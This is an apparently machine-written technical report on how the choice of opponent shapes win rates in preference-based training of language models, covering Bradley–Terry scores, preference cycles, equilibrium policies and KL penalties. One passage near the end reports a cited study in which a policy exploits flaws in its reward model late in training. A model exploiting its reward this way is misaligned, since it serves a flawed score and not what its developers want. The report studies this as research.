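# How the choice of opponent determines which response has the highest win rate

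## What a win rate measures, and against whom

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one side wins. In work on large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, a person or another model usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers rely on these picks because much of what they want from a response, such as a clear explanation or a fitting tone, can't be checked against an answer key. They use the picks to train models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models.

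A win rate depends on both the model and its opponent, which someone has to choose. A model that wins 90% of the time may be excellent, or its opponent may be poor.

### Preference probability and win rate

P(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b. It satisfies P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1, and a response compared with itself has P(a, a) = 1/2. The randomness can come entirely from the choice of rater. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines P(a, b) as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers a, so P(a, b) = 0.7 could mean that 70% of people firmly prefer a and 30% firmly prefer b.

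A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The opponent distribution, written μ, is the distribution that supplies the responses on the other side of the comparison. It may be a policy, a mixture of policies, or a single fixed text. The win rate of a response y against μ is then

w(y; μ) = the average of P(y, y′) over responses y′ from μ.

Suppose the opponent writes response b 70% of the time and response c 30% of the time, and raters prefer a to b with probability 0.6 and a to c with probability 0.2. Then a's win rate is w(a; μ) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the opponent instead writes b 30% of the time and c 70%, a's win rate falls to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

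The win rate of a whole policy also averages over the responses the policy writes and over prompts. Munos and colleagues report policy win rates for models that write summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as judge. One of their models, trained by playing against itself, had a win rate of 98.3% against the model from which training started and 48.9% against a model trained by conventional RLHF.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that a win rate is the only sensible thing to measure. They split preference data into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two competitors that supply the responses, and the raters' verdicts. The experimenter chooses everything except the verdicts. They require a model's score to rise when raters prefer its output more, and to weight prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses by how often each occurs. Only a win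 rate, or a version that first applies an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements. The proof takes the opponent as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

### Where the opponent comes from

When a policy is trained on a preference dataset, the opponent can be the model that wrote the dataset's responses, even if nobody names it as one. These datasets typically hold pairs of responses with a record of which one the rater picked. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) models the two responses as independent draws from one policy μ. Its method, identity preference optimization, fits a policy directly to the recorded picks. The paper proves that the method's target is the policy that maximizes its win rate against μ minus a penalty for drifting (explained below).

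The more common method also involves a hidden opponent. Developers first train a reward model to give each response a single score, then train the policy to score well. Munos and colleagues point out that the score depends on an implicit comparison with the responses in the reward model's training data, so a different set of responses would generally have given different scores.

In reinforcement learning with a judge, the opponent may be a single reference answer for each prompt. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from MiniMax, describes this setup for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Various internal and external models write candidate answers. The developers check the quality of these answers and run a Swiss-style tournament to choose the reference. During training, the judge scores each response −1 if it is worse than the reference answer, 0 if it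 is similar and 1 if it is better. If ties count as half a win, an average score of s corresponds to a win rate of (1 + s)/2, so an average of 0.2 means a win rate of 60% against the reference answers.

The set-up can bias the comparison. A judge prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels one response "a model-generated answer that may need improvement" and the other "a high-quality reference answer". The prompt also includes an instruction to be impartial, but a judge that sees these labels may not return the same P as one that doesn't.

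The model's own samples can also serve as the opponent. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the current model write K responses to a prompt. They score each response by its average result against all K, then raise the probability of those with high averages. They average the log-odds of a preference, while most similar methods average the probability. After each update the K responses come from a new model, so the opponent changes with the policy.

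In evaluation, the opponent is usually a baseline, a single fixed model that every entrant on a leaderboard faces. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues measured their models against OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, which was also the judge. Their best run raised the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 23.3% to 48.3%, slightly below the 50% that would match the baseline. A different baseline would have given different percentages and might have ranked the models differently, as a later section describes.

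### Two jobs for the word "reference"

Papers in this field use "reference" both for the opponent and for the policy that a training penalty keeps the model close to, which this report calls the KL reference, π_ref. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which studies drawing N responses and keeping the one with the top score, the reference policy "specifies the opponent". The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy π writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref would rarely produce. Developers add it to stop the model from drifting away from one known to behave reasonably.

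Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues keep the two apart in their objective, which is to maximize

(win rate of π against μ) − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(w(y; μ)/τ). The opponent enters only through the win rate, and the KL reference only as a starting weight.

Suppose two responses have win rates of 0.4 and 0.7 against some opponent, the KL reference produces them 90% and 10% of the time respectively, and τ = 0.1. The trained policy then produces the second response about 69% of the time. If the KL reference produced each response half the time, the trained policy would produce the second about 95% of the time. If both responses won equally often against the opponent, the trained policy would keep the original 90% and 10%. A response that the KL reference never produces has zero probability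 under the trained policy, whatever its win rate.

The opponent and the KL reference are easy to confuse because one model often serves as both. Zhang and colleagues write that the opponent is "usually the same as" the KL reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the two different symbols but at one point still call the opponent, μ, "the reference policy". Munos and colleagues use μ for the KL reference and another symbol for the opponent.

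Their experiments show that the KL reference and the opponent can be different models. All the game-trained models had the starting model as their KL reference. One run also used the starting model as its opponent, while another used the current policy. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the second run's summaries beat the first's 78.9% of the time.

### One score per response: the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which gives each response a single score r and sets P(a, b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), the logistic function of the difference in scores. The scores therefore determine the win probability for every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, so the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778.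 The odds of 1.5 and 2.33 multiply to 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5/4.5.

That is a strong requirement. Strong stochastic transitivity is weaker and requires only that P(A, C) be at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C), so here at least 0.7. If raters preferred A to C 72% of the time, their preferences would satisfy this condition but violate Bradley–Terry.

The Bradley–Terry model also has trouble with extreme preferences. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, a response that raters always prefer needs a score infinitely far above its rival's. The model's advantage is simplicity, since when it holds exactly, the same response is best against every opponent (the next section gives the conditions). A win rate doesn't depend on the model, because it is an average of preference probabilities, wherever those come from.

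### A majority that goes in a circle

Majority preferences can fail to fit any set of scores, even when each rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a classic example from voting theory. One third of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. The first and last groups prefer a to b, so P(a, b) = 2/3. By the same count, P(b, c) = 2/3 and P(c, a) = 2/3. These preferences form a cycle, and scores that matched them would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties or cycles, some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers, though the exact probabilities may still not fit Bradley–Terry.

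Trained reward models have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of preference data, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each. These models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while a model that can represent cycles predicted 100%. Any ranking by score gets at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, so its accuracy can't exceed about 67% when the three are equally common. Because the datasets were built to contain cycles, the experiment doesn't show how often cycles occur naturally.

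Liu and colleagues give theoretical results on how often cycles occur. With three responses and randomly drawn shares of the six possible rankings, about 6% of populations have a cyclic majority. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast, provided that each rater's ranking is an independent random draw in which no response is overwhelmingly favoured. Real raters agree far more than this on some prompts, such as those with one correct and one wrong answer. A cycle among a thousand responses also may not involve the best ones.

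A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. There can be at most one, and the three-group example has none. One can still exist when other responses form a cycle, as in another of Liu and colleagues' examples, where three responses beat each other in a cycle and a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

### Best responses and the policy that nobody beats

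A best response to an opponent distribution is a response or policy with the highest win rate against it. Because a policy's win rate is an average over its responses, mixing several responses cannot give a higher win rate than always writing the best one. In the three-group example, the best response to an opponent that always writes response *a* is to always write *c*, which wins two times in three.

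Against that choice, however, b wins two times in three. An equilibrium policy is one that no opponent beats more than half the time. Other names for it are the Nash policy, the von Neumann winner and the maximal lottery. In the example it writes each response a third of the time:

| Win rate of | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| always b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
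| always c | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| equal mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For any set of preferences, the highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is exactly one half. No policy can guarantee more, because its opponent may be a copy of it, and by symmetry a policy wins half its comparisons with itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which Munos and colleagues apply here, implies that some policy does guarantee one half. By this theorem, the best win rate a policy can guarantee without knowing its opponent equals the lowest win rate an opponent can hold a policy to when the policy knows that opponent. A policy that knows its opponent can always copy it and win half the time, so the guarantee cannot be lower than one half.

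Liu and colleagues show that when there are no ties, the only equilibrium policy always writes the Condorcet winner if one exists. If none exists, the equilibrium policy has to mix at least three responses. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture serves a divided population better than a reward model does. In their version of the three-group example, a tiny change in the size of one group changes which response has the highest reward, so a policy trained fully on the reward switches from one response to the other, while the equilibrium shares barely move. These results don't establish whether users want a model that varies its answers to the same question.

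Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this guarantee. It equals the best possible opponent's win rate against the policy, minus one half, so an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. A policy that always writes a has an exploitability of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, because an opponent can always write c, but it would still have a win rate of 67% on a leaderboard whose baseline always writes b.

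## How the best response changes with the opponent

Treating the opponent distribution μ as something to vary shows which opponents favour which response, and when the choice has no effect.

### One region of opponents for each response

The win rate w(y; μ) averages the numbers P(y, y′) with weights μ(y′), so it is linear in μ. If an opponent draws its responses from μ₁ a share t of the time and from μ₂ the rest of the time, then

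w(y; μ) = t × w(y; μ₁) + (1 − t) × w(y; μ₂).

Suppose y has the highest win rate against both μ₁ and μ₂. A response's win rate against a blend of the two is a weighted average of its win rates against each, so no rival z does better than y against any blend. The opponents against which y is best therefore form a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. On the border between the regions of y and z, w(y; μ) = w(z; μ). This equation is linear in μ, so the border is flat.

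With three possible responses, each opponent can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with the opponents that always write the same response at the corners. Straight lines divide the triangle into regions, each with its own best response. If the opponent changes gradually, as a model does during training, the best response stays the same until the opponent crosses a line, then switches abruptly. Each prompt has its own triangle, so the best response to the same opponent model can be a solid answer on one prompt and a flashy one on another.

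For any two responses a and b, let m = P(a, b) − 1/2 be the margin by which raters prefer a. Against an opponent that always writes a, response a wins half the time and b wins 1 − P(a, b) of the time, so a leads by m. Against an opponent that always writes b, response a wins P(a, b) of the time and b wins half, so a also leads by m. The order can reverse only if the opponent sometimes writes a third response, c. If b does better than a against c by d = P(b, c) − P(a, c), and the opponent writes only a, b and c, then b has the higher win rate once c makes up more than m/(m + d) of the opponent's responses.

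### How a weak opponent reverses a majority preference

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a solid answer S, a flashy answer X, or a weak answer W. Raters prefer S to X with probability 0.6, S to W with probability 0.8, and X to W with probability 0.95.

| Win rate of | against S | against X | against W |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| X | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| W | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

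If an opponent always writes the same answer, the best response is the row with the largest number in that answer's column. That is S in the first two columns and X in the third. X beats W in 95% of comparisons and S beats W in 80%, even though S is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle.

S's win rate is 0.1 higher than X's against S and against X, but 0.15 lower against W. If the opponent writes W a fraction q of the time, S's overall lead over X is therefore 0.1 × (1 − q) − 0.15 × q = 0.1 − 0.25q. S is the best response when q is below 40%, and X is the best response when q is above 40%. If the opponent writes S and W half the time each, S wins 65% of the time and X wins 67.5%. W is never the best response, because X has a higher win rate than W whatever the opponent writes.

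These numbers could occur even if every rater is consistent. They fit a population in which 55% of raters rank the answers S, X, W from best to worst, 20% rank them X, S, W, another 20% rank them X, W, S, and 5% rank them S, W, X. S is the more divisive answer because 60% of raters put it first and 20% put it last, compared with 40% and 5% for X. A comparison with W shows only whether a rater prefers an answer to W. Only X beats W for the 20% of raters who rank W between X and S, and only S beats W for the 5% who rank W between S and X, so X's win rate against W is 15 points higher.

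*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives a smaller example of the same effect. Five people rank three colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to none. Adding up the votes from all the pairings gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. By the formula above, red overtakes blue once the opponent writes green more than 20% of the time. Blue would win if green were not an option, even though nobody ranks green first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that conventional RLHF would train a model to answer red.

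Their conclusion rests on a property of reward models, which Munos and colleagues also derive. Suppose the training pairs are independent draws from some policy π. When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to them, the slope of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score of a response z is proportional to

π(z) × (the true win rate of z against π − its win rate against π according to the fitted scores).

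At the best fit this slope is zero, so the fitted and true win rates are equal for every response that π writes. Because the fitted win rate rises with the score, the scores rank responses by their true win rate against π. If π writes W half the time, the reward model therefore scores X above S, although raters prefer S in a direct comparison. A policy trained fully on that reward would always write X, even though its training objective doesn't include an opponent.

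Where the border falls also depends on what the method averages. Zhang and colleagues average the log-odds of a preference, which gives more weight to lopsided wins. S's log-odds are 0.41 higher than X's against S and X but 1.56 lower against W, so X has the higher average once W's share reaches about 21%. Against an opponent that writes W 30% of the time, S has the higher average probability but X has the higher average log-odds.

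### Three responses in a cycle

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it can be best against some opponent. For example, if P(A, B) = 0.7, P(B, C) = 0.6 and P(C, A) = 0.8, then among these three responses A has the highest win rate against B, B has the highest against C, and C has the highest against A.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | against all three equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
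| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.567 |

C is the best response to A, A is the best response to B, and B is the best response to C. Against an opponent that writes each response a third of the time, C has the highest win rate, 0.567, because it beats A by a large margin. It still loses to B 60% of the time.

The borders follow from the same formula:

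- A does better than B when the opponent writes C less than 1/3 of the time.
- B does better than C when the opponent writes A less than 1/6 of the time.
- C does better than A when the opponent writes B less than 1/2 of the time.

A is the best response when the opponent writes B more than half the time and C less than a third of the time. The conditions for B and C can be derived in the same way. The borders between the three regions meet at the opponent that writes A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which is the equilibrium policy for these preferences.

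Raters with strict rankings couldn't produce a cycle this strong. Each of them can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities among such raters add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the raters must agree with all three statements. In the three-group example from voting theory, the probabilities are 2/3 each and add up to exactly 2.

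Models can beat each other in a cycle even when raters agree on how to rank the individual responses. Munos and colleagues show this with an example adapted from non-transitive dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and raters always prefer the higher number. The first policy writes 2, 4 or 9, the second writes 1, 6 or 8, and the third writes 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. The best single response is 9 against any opponent, but a developer who has to pick one of these three policies would pick a different one for each opponent.

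### When the opponent makes no difference

Strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly when, for any two responses, the one that raters prefer in a direct comparison also has at least as high a win rate against every opponent.

Suppose the condition holds and P(a, b) ≥ 1/2, and let c be any third response. If P(b, c) ≥ 1/2, the condition implies that P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c). If P(b, c) < 1/2 and P(a, c) ≥ 1/2, the same inequality is immediate. If both are below 1/2, raters prefer c to a, and they prefer a to b at least half the time. The condition then gives P(c, b) ≥ P(c, a), or equivalently P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c). So a does at least as well as b against every third response. It also does at least as well when the opponent writes a or b, because P(a, b) ≥ 1/2. Averaging with the weights of any μ preserves the inequality.

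For the converse, assume that the preferred response does at least as well against every opponent, and that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 1/2. Comparing a with b against the opponent c gives P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c). Comparing b with c against the opponent a gives P(b, a) ≥ P(c, a), which is the same as P(a, c) ≥ P(a, b). Together, these two lower bounds on P(a, c) are strong stochastic transitivity.

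Under this condition, the ranking of responses is the same for every opponent, although two responses with different win rates against one opponent may tie against another. A weaker condition is enough to keep only the best response the same. If one row of the table has the largest number in every column, that response is always best, even if the lower-ranked responses swap places.

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which P(a, c) is the logistic function of r(a) − r(c). This rises with r(a) for every c, so a response with a higher score does better against every opponent. The same holds for any other increasing function of the difference in scores. Zhang and Ranganath state that under Bradley–Terry, one policy maximizes the win rate against all opponents, and that it also maximizes any version of the win rate that first applies an increasing function to each preference probability.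 By the proof above, strong stochastic transitivity is enough for both claims, because an increasing function preserves the order of the probabilities. The preferences among S, X and W violate this condition. Given P(S, X) = 0.6 and P(X, W) = 0.95, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(S, W) to be at least 0.95 and Bradley–Terry requires 0.966, but the actual value is 0.8.

The guarantee also assumes that the policy can put all its weight on the top response. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly and the guarantee still fails. A poor, a good and a middling response have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy has to write the poor response exactly twice as often as the good one. It can write the poor and good responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, always write the middling response, or mix these two options. The first option has the higher average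 score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the middling response beats it in 50 of 99 comparisons.

Here too, which response wins more often depends on the opponent. The blend does better against an opponent that always writes the good response (23.3% versus 18.2%), while the middling response does better against one that always writes the poor response (66.7% versus 63.3%). No developer would impose this exact constraint, but Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect.

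### Responses that no opponent makes best

Some responses are never the best choice, whatever the opponent. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (David Pearce, 1984) proves a general result about when this happens. Applied to win rates, the result means that a response is a best response to some distribution of opponents unless a mixture of other responses has a higher win rate against every opponent.

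The argument uses von Neumann's minimax theorem again. Fix a response y and consider a game in which one player picks an opponent μ and the other picks a policy σ and receives w(σ; μ) − w(y; μ). The second player can always get zero by copying y. By the theorem, if no σ guarantees a positive amount, then some μ holds the second player to zero, and y is a best response to that μ. If some σ does guarantee a positive amount, then that σ has a higher win rate than y against every opponent.

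The mixture is necessary because sometimes no single response does better than y against every opponent, even though y is never the best response. Take the three-group example, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with probability 2/3 each, and add a response h that loses to each of them with probability 0.55. Against c, h wins 45% of the time and a wins only 33%, so a is not better than h against every opponent. Similarly, b does worse than h against a, and c does worse than h against b. But an equal mixture of a, b and c wins 50% of the time against each of the three, compared with 45% for h. Against h, the mixture wins 55% of the time, compared with 50% for h against itself. The mixture therefore does better than h against every opponent, so no opponent makes h the best response.

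A shorter argument shows that a response like h, which loses to every other response more than half the time, is never a best response. A policy that copies its opponent wins half its comparisons, so a best response must win at least half. But h wins less than half against any opponent that ever writes something else, and if the opponent always writes h, every other response wins more often than h does.

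Pearce's result also shows how much control choosing the opponent gives over which response wins. In the first example, the right opponent can make S or X win, but no opponent can make W win. In the cycle, any of the three responses can win with the right opponent.

### How often preferences fail the condition

Cycles are the most visible failure of strong stochastic transitivity, but they make up a small part of the cases in which the best response depends on the opponent. When the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses are random, exactly 1/16 of populations have a cycle, a proportion Liu and colleagues put at about 6%. In another 3/8, a Condorcet winner exists, but a different response has a higher win rate against the third, as X does against W. The best response therefore depends on the opponent in 7/16 of populations, or about 44%, and only one in seven of those has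 a cycle. These fractions can be calculated exactly because the differences between the shares of opposite rankings, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, are distributed like three independent Laplace variables, up to a common scale. Real populations agree more than random ones, so 44% is not an estimate for real data.

Their theorem that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows applies to panels of at least three raters. With n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three responses. In the more general version of the theorem, each rater ranks the responses by drawing them one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights λ. The weights must lie between two positive bounds, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

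In this model of raters, the first time a rater draws either response i or response j, it is i with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ. So if P is measured over the whole population that the raters come from, it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and has no cycles. The theorem's cycles appear in the majority votes of a fixed panel. They matter for a dataset in which three people judge each pair, but the theorem gives little evidence about whether the preferences of a large population are cyclic.

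If three responses are equally good and a judge compares each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore treat choices as probabilities and test whether a transitive chooser could have produced them. Such a chooser might have a single ranking and make occasional errors, or have several rankings and draw one each time. In the second case, the best response can still change with the opponent, because a mixture of consistent rankings produced the failures with S, X and W and with the five voters. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, allows for chance by comparing the share of cyclic triples with the share that coin flips, or a fitted Bradley–Terry model,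 would produce from the same number of comparisons.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, counts three-way cycles in model judges' verdicts. GPT-4o's verdicts were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The count leaves out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the last verdict can't create a cycle. If the percentages refer to the remaining triples, coin flips would produce cycles in one third of them, so all three judges were more consistent than chance. Some of their cycles may still be noise between answers of similar quality, and the count misses every failure of strong stochastic transitivity that isn't a cycle.

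Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test strong stochastic transitivity in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models whose weights anyone can download to compare every pair from sets of 50 items. The models had to pick the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's judgments on self-driving cars. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels. For each triple, they measured how far P(a, c) fell short of the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c), then compared the average shortfall with what a single ranking plus noise would produce.

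The shortfall was larger than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and it was significant in every combination when the wording and order were fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The failures also appeared in comparisons of city populations, where a correct ranking exists.

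With this many samples, however, a statistically significant failure can still be small. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each set of choices needed, and one was enough for 8 of 29 sets, including those of Google's Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks. Also, none of the four tasks was judging which of two responses is better.

There is less evidence on people. In the same study, describing human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings, so one score per item doesn't describe them well. But moral dilemmas divide people more than most requests to a chatbot do. Few published studies count how often people's preferences between model responses form cycles or otherwise violate strong stochastic transitivity.

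Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the best response changes with the opponent. They trained preference models on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs, giving each response both an ordinary score and a component that can represent cycles. Adding the cyclic component to a plain Bradley–Terry model raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model picks the right response out of four. Accuracy rose from 55.93% to 57.63% with a small base model and from 70.10% to 70.95% with a larger one.

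These gains are weak evidence of how common cycles are. Removing individual design features from Huang and colleagues' model changed its average accuracy by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, about the size of the gain itself. They also found that the cyclic component may have picked up some ordinary ranking information. A benchmark that asks for the correct answer among incorrect ones leaves little room for cycles, since a single score per response is enough to rank the correct answer first.

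## How the opponent's strength affects what a win rate can distinguish

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same response has the highest win rate against every opponent, but the opponent affects the gap between the responses' win rates. For example, if two responses have scores of 3 and 4, raters prefer the better one 73.1% of the time in a direct comparison. Against an opponent whose responses always score 0, the two win 95.3% and 98.2% of their comparisons, a gap of about 3 percentage points. Against an opponent whose responses always score 3.5, they win 37.8% and 62.2%, a gap of about 24 points.

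The gap closes because no win rate can exceed 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising a response's score by a small amount δ raises its win rate w by about δ × w × (1 − w). The multiplier w × (1 − w) is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A win rate is saturated when it is so close to 0% or 100% that a large change in quality barely moves it.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

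These gaps wouldn't matter if training always ended with a policy that writes only the best response. The KL penalty stops training short of that point, and the size of the gaps then decides how far the policy moves. The objective, the win rate of π against μ minus τ × KL(π, π_ref), is maximized by the policy given earlier,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w(y; μ)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that for every response, log(π/π_ref) equals log(π/π\*) + w/τ − log Z. Averaging over the responses that π writes gives

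KL(π, π_ref) = KL(π, π\*) + (win rate of π against μ)/τ − log Z.

Substituting this into the objective cancels the win rate and leaves τ × log Z − τ × KL(π, π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π\*, so maximizing the penalized win rate is the same as fitting the policy to π\*, as Zhang and Ranganath point out.

For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × exp((w(a; μ) − w(b; μ))/τ).

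With τ = 0.1, the gap against the opponent at 0 multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(0.0294/0.1), or about 1.3, while the gap against the opponent at 3.5 multiplies them by about 11.6. If the KL reference produces the two responses equally often, the trained policy produces the better one 57% of the time when trained against the opponent at 0 and 92% of the time when trained against the opponent at 3.5.

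The weak opponent also makes it hard to distinguish among the best responses. A response with a score of 3 already beats it 95.3% of the time, so no response can have a win rate more than 4.7 points higher, and the penalized optimum can't favour any response over that one by a factor of more than 1.6. The weak opponent is better for distinguishing responses at the low end of the scale. A response with a score of 0 beats it half the time, and the optimum favours a score of 3 over a score of 0 by a factor of 92, compared with 33 against the stronger opponent. A weak opponent can therefore be useful for a model that still writes many bad responses, but it becomes less useful as the model improves.

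A developer could lower τ to compensate. At τ = 0.012, the optimum against the weak opponent again favours the score of 4 over the score of 3 by a factor of 11.6. But this also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. Overrating a response by one percentage point multiplies its odds by 1.1 at τ = 0.1 and by 2.3 at τ = 0.012.

### How many comparisons it takes to see the gap

An evaluator who estimates the two win rates by sampling has the same problem. To tell win rates p and q apart, the number of comparisons needed for each response is approximately

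n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)².

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time. Against the opponent at 0, each response needs about 570 comparisons. Against the opponent at 3.5, each needs about 62. Comparing the two responses directly takes about 35 comparisons in total.

When one side nearly always wins, verdicts vary less, which reduces the number of comparisons (n) needed to tell two responses apart. But the gap between the responses' win rates also shrinks, which increases n by more. For a fixed small difference in scores, n is proportional to 1/(w × (1 − w)), where w is the win rate. Telling the responses apart therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons at a win rate of 99% as at 50%.

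Suppose each trial compares both responses with the same opponent and gives an independent verdict on each. Only trials in which one response wins and the other loses help show which is better. Under Bradley–Terry, the better response wins 73.1% of those trials whatever the opponent's strength, which is also how often it would beat the other response in a direct comparison. The opponent's strength affects only how often such trials occur. They make up 6% of trials when its strength is 0 and 53% when its strength is 3.5.

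### An opponent too strong to beat

An opponent with a score of 7 is as far above the two responses as the opponent at 0 is below them, and their win rates against it are just as close together.

| Opponent's score | Score 3 wins | Score 4 wins | Factor favouring score 4 at τ = 0.1 | Comparisons per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 1.3 | about 570 |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 11.6 | about 62 |
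| 7 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.3 | about 570 |

In training, the two kinds of saturation tend to occur at different times. A fixed opponent that starts out evenly matched becomes too weak as the policy improves, while an opponent that is too strong hinders the policy's learning at the start.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar early effect. The study passes reward-model scores through S-shaped curves before training on them. A logistic curve centred on the starting model's score gives the Bradley–Terry win rate against that model, and shifting the curve to the right works much like choosing a stronger opponent. Centred curves consistently led to higher win rates than uncentred ones. A curve shifted to the right led to lower win rates early in training because it was nearly flat where the policy started. The curve then rose and levelled off abruptly, after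 which the policy began to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking.

Very hard opponents also gave the lowest accuracy in a mathematics experiment in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), which trains a pool of models by having them compete. Accuracy was 0.861 with the opponents that had the largest gap, 0.875 with those that had the smallest, and 0.878 with a schedule that gradually moved to harder opponents. These three runs lasted two rounds each, so their results can be compared with one another but not with those of the default method, which ran for eight. About 41% of the contests were draws, which also limits how much could be learned from any opponent.

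Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, varied the opponent's strength more systematically. In their method, the reward for a response is its probability of beating one fixed answer to the same prompt. They chose that answer by sampling several responses from the starting model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The trained model's overall score on an internal test rose from 39.2 with a single random answer to 40.7 with the best of 5 and 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50.

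A strong opponent may explain part of that fall. If a judge ranked all responses consistently, a fresh draw from the starting model would beat the best of 30 earlier draws only once in 31 attempts, and the best of 50 once in 51. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the reward model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it picks from more candidates. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the differences are small.

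The opponent's strength alone doesn't explain one of their results. Using the worst of 5 answers as the opponent gave 40.1, better than using a random answer, even though a random answer from the starting model gives that model a win rate of exactly 50%, where the signal is strongest. They attribute this to consistency, because a random answer may be good on one prompt and poor on the next, so the same reward means different things on different prompts.

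### What a reward model gains and loses without an opponent

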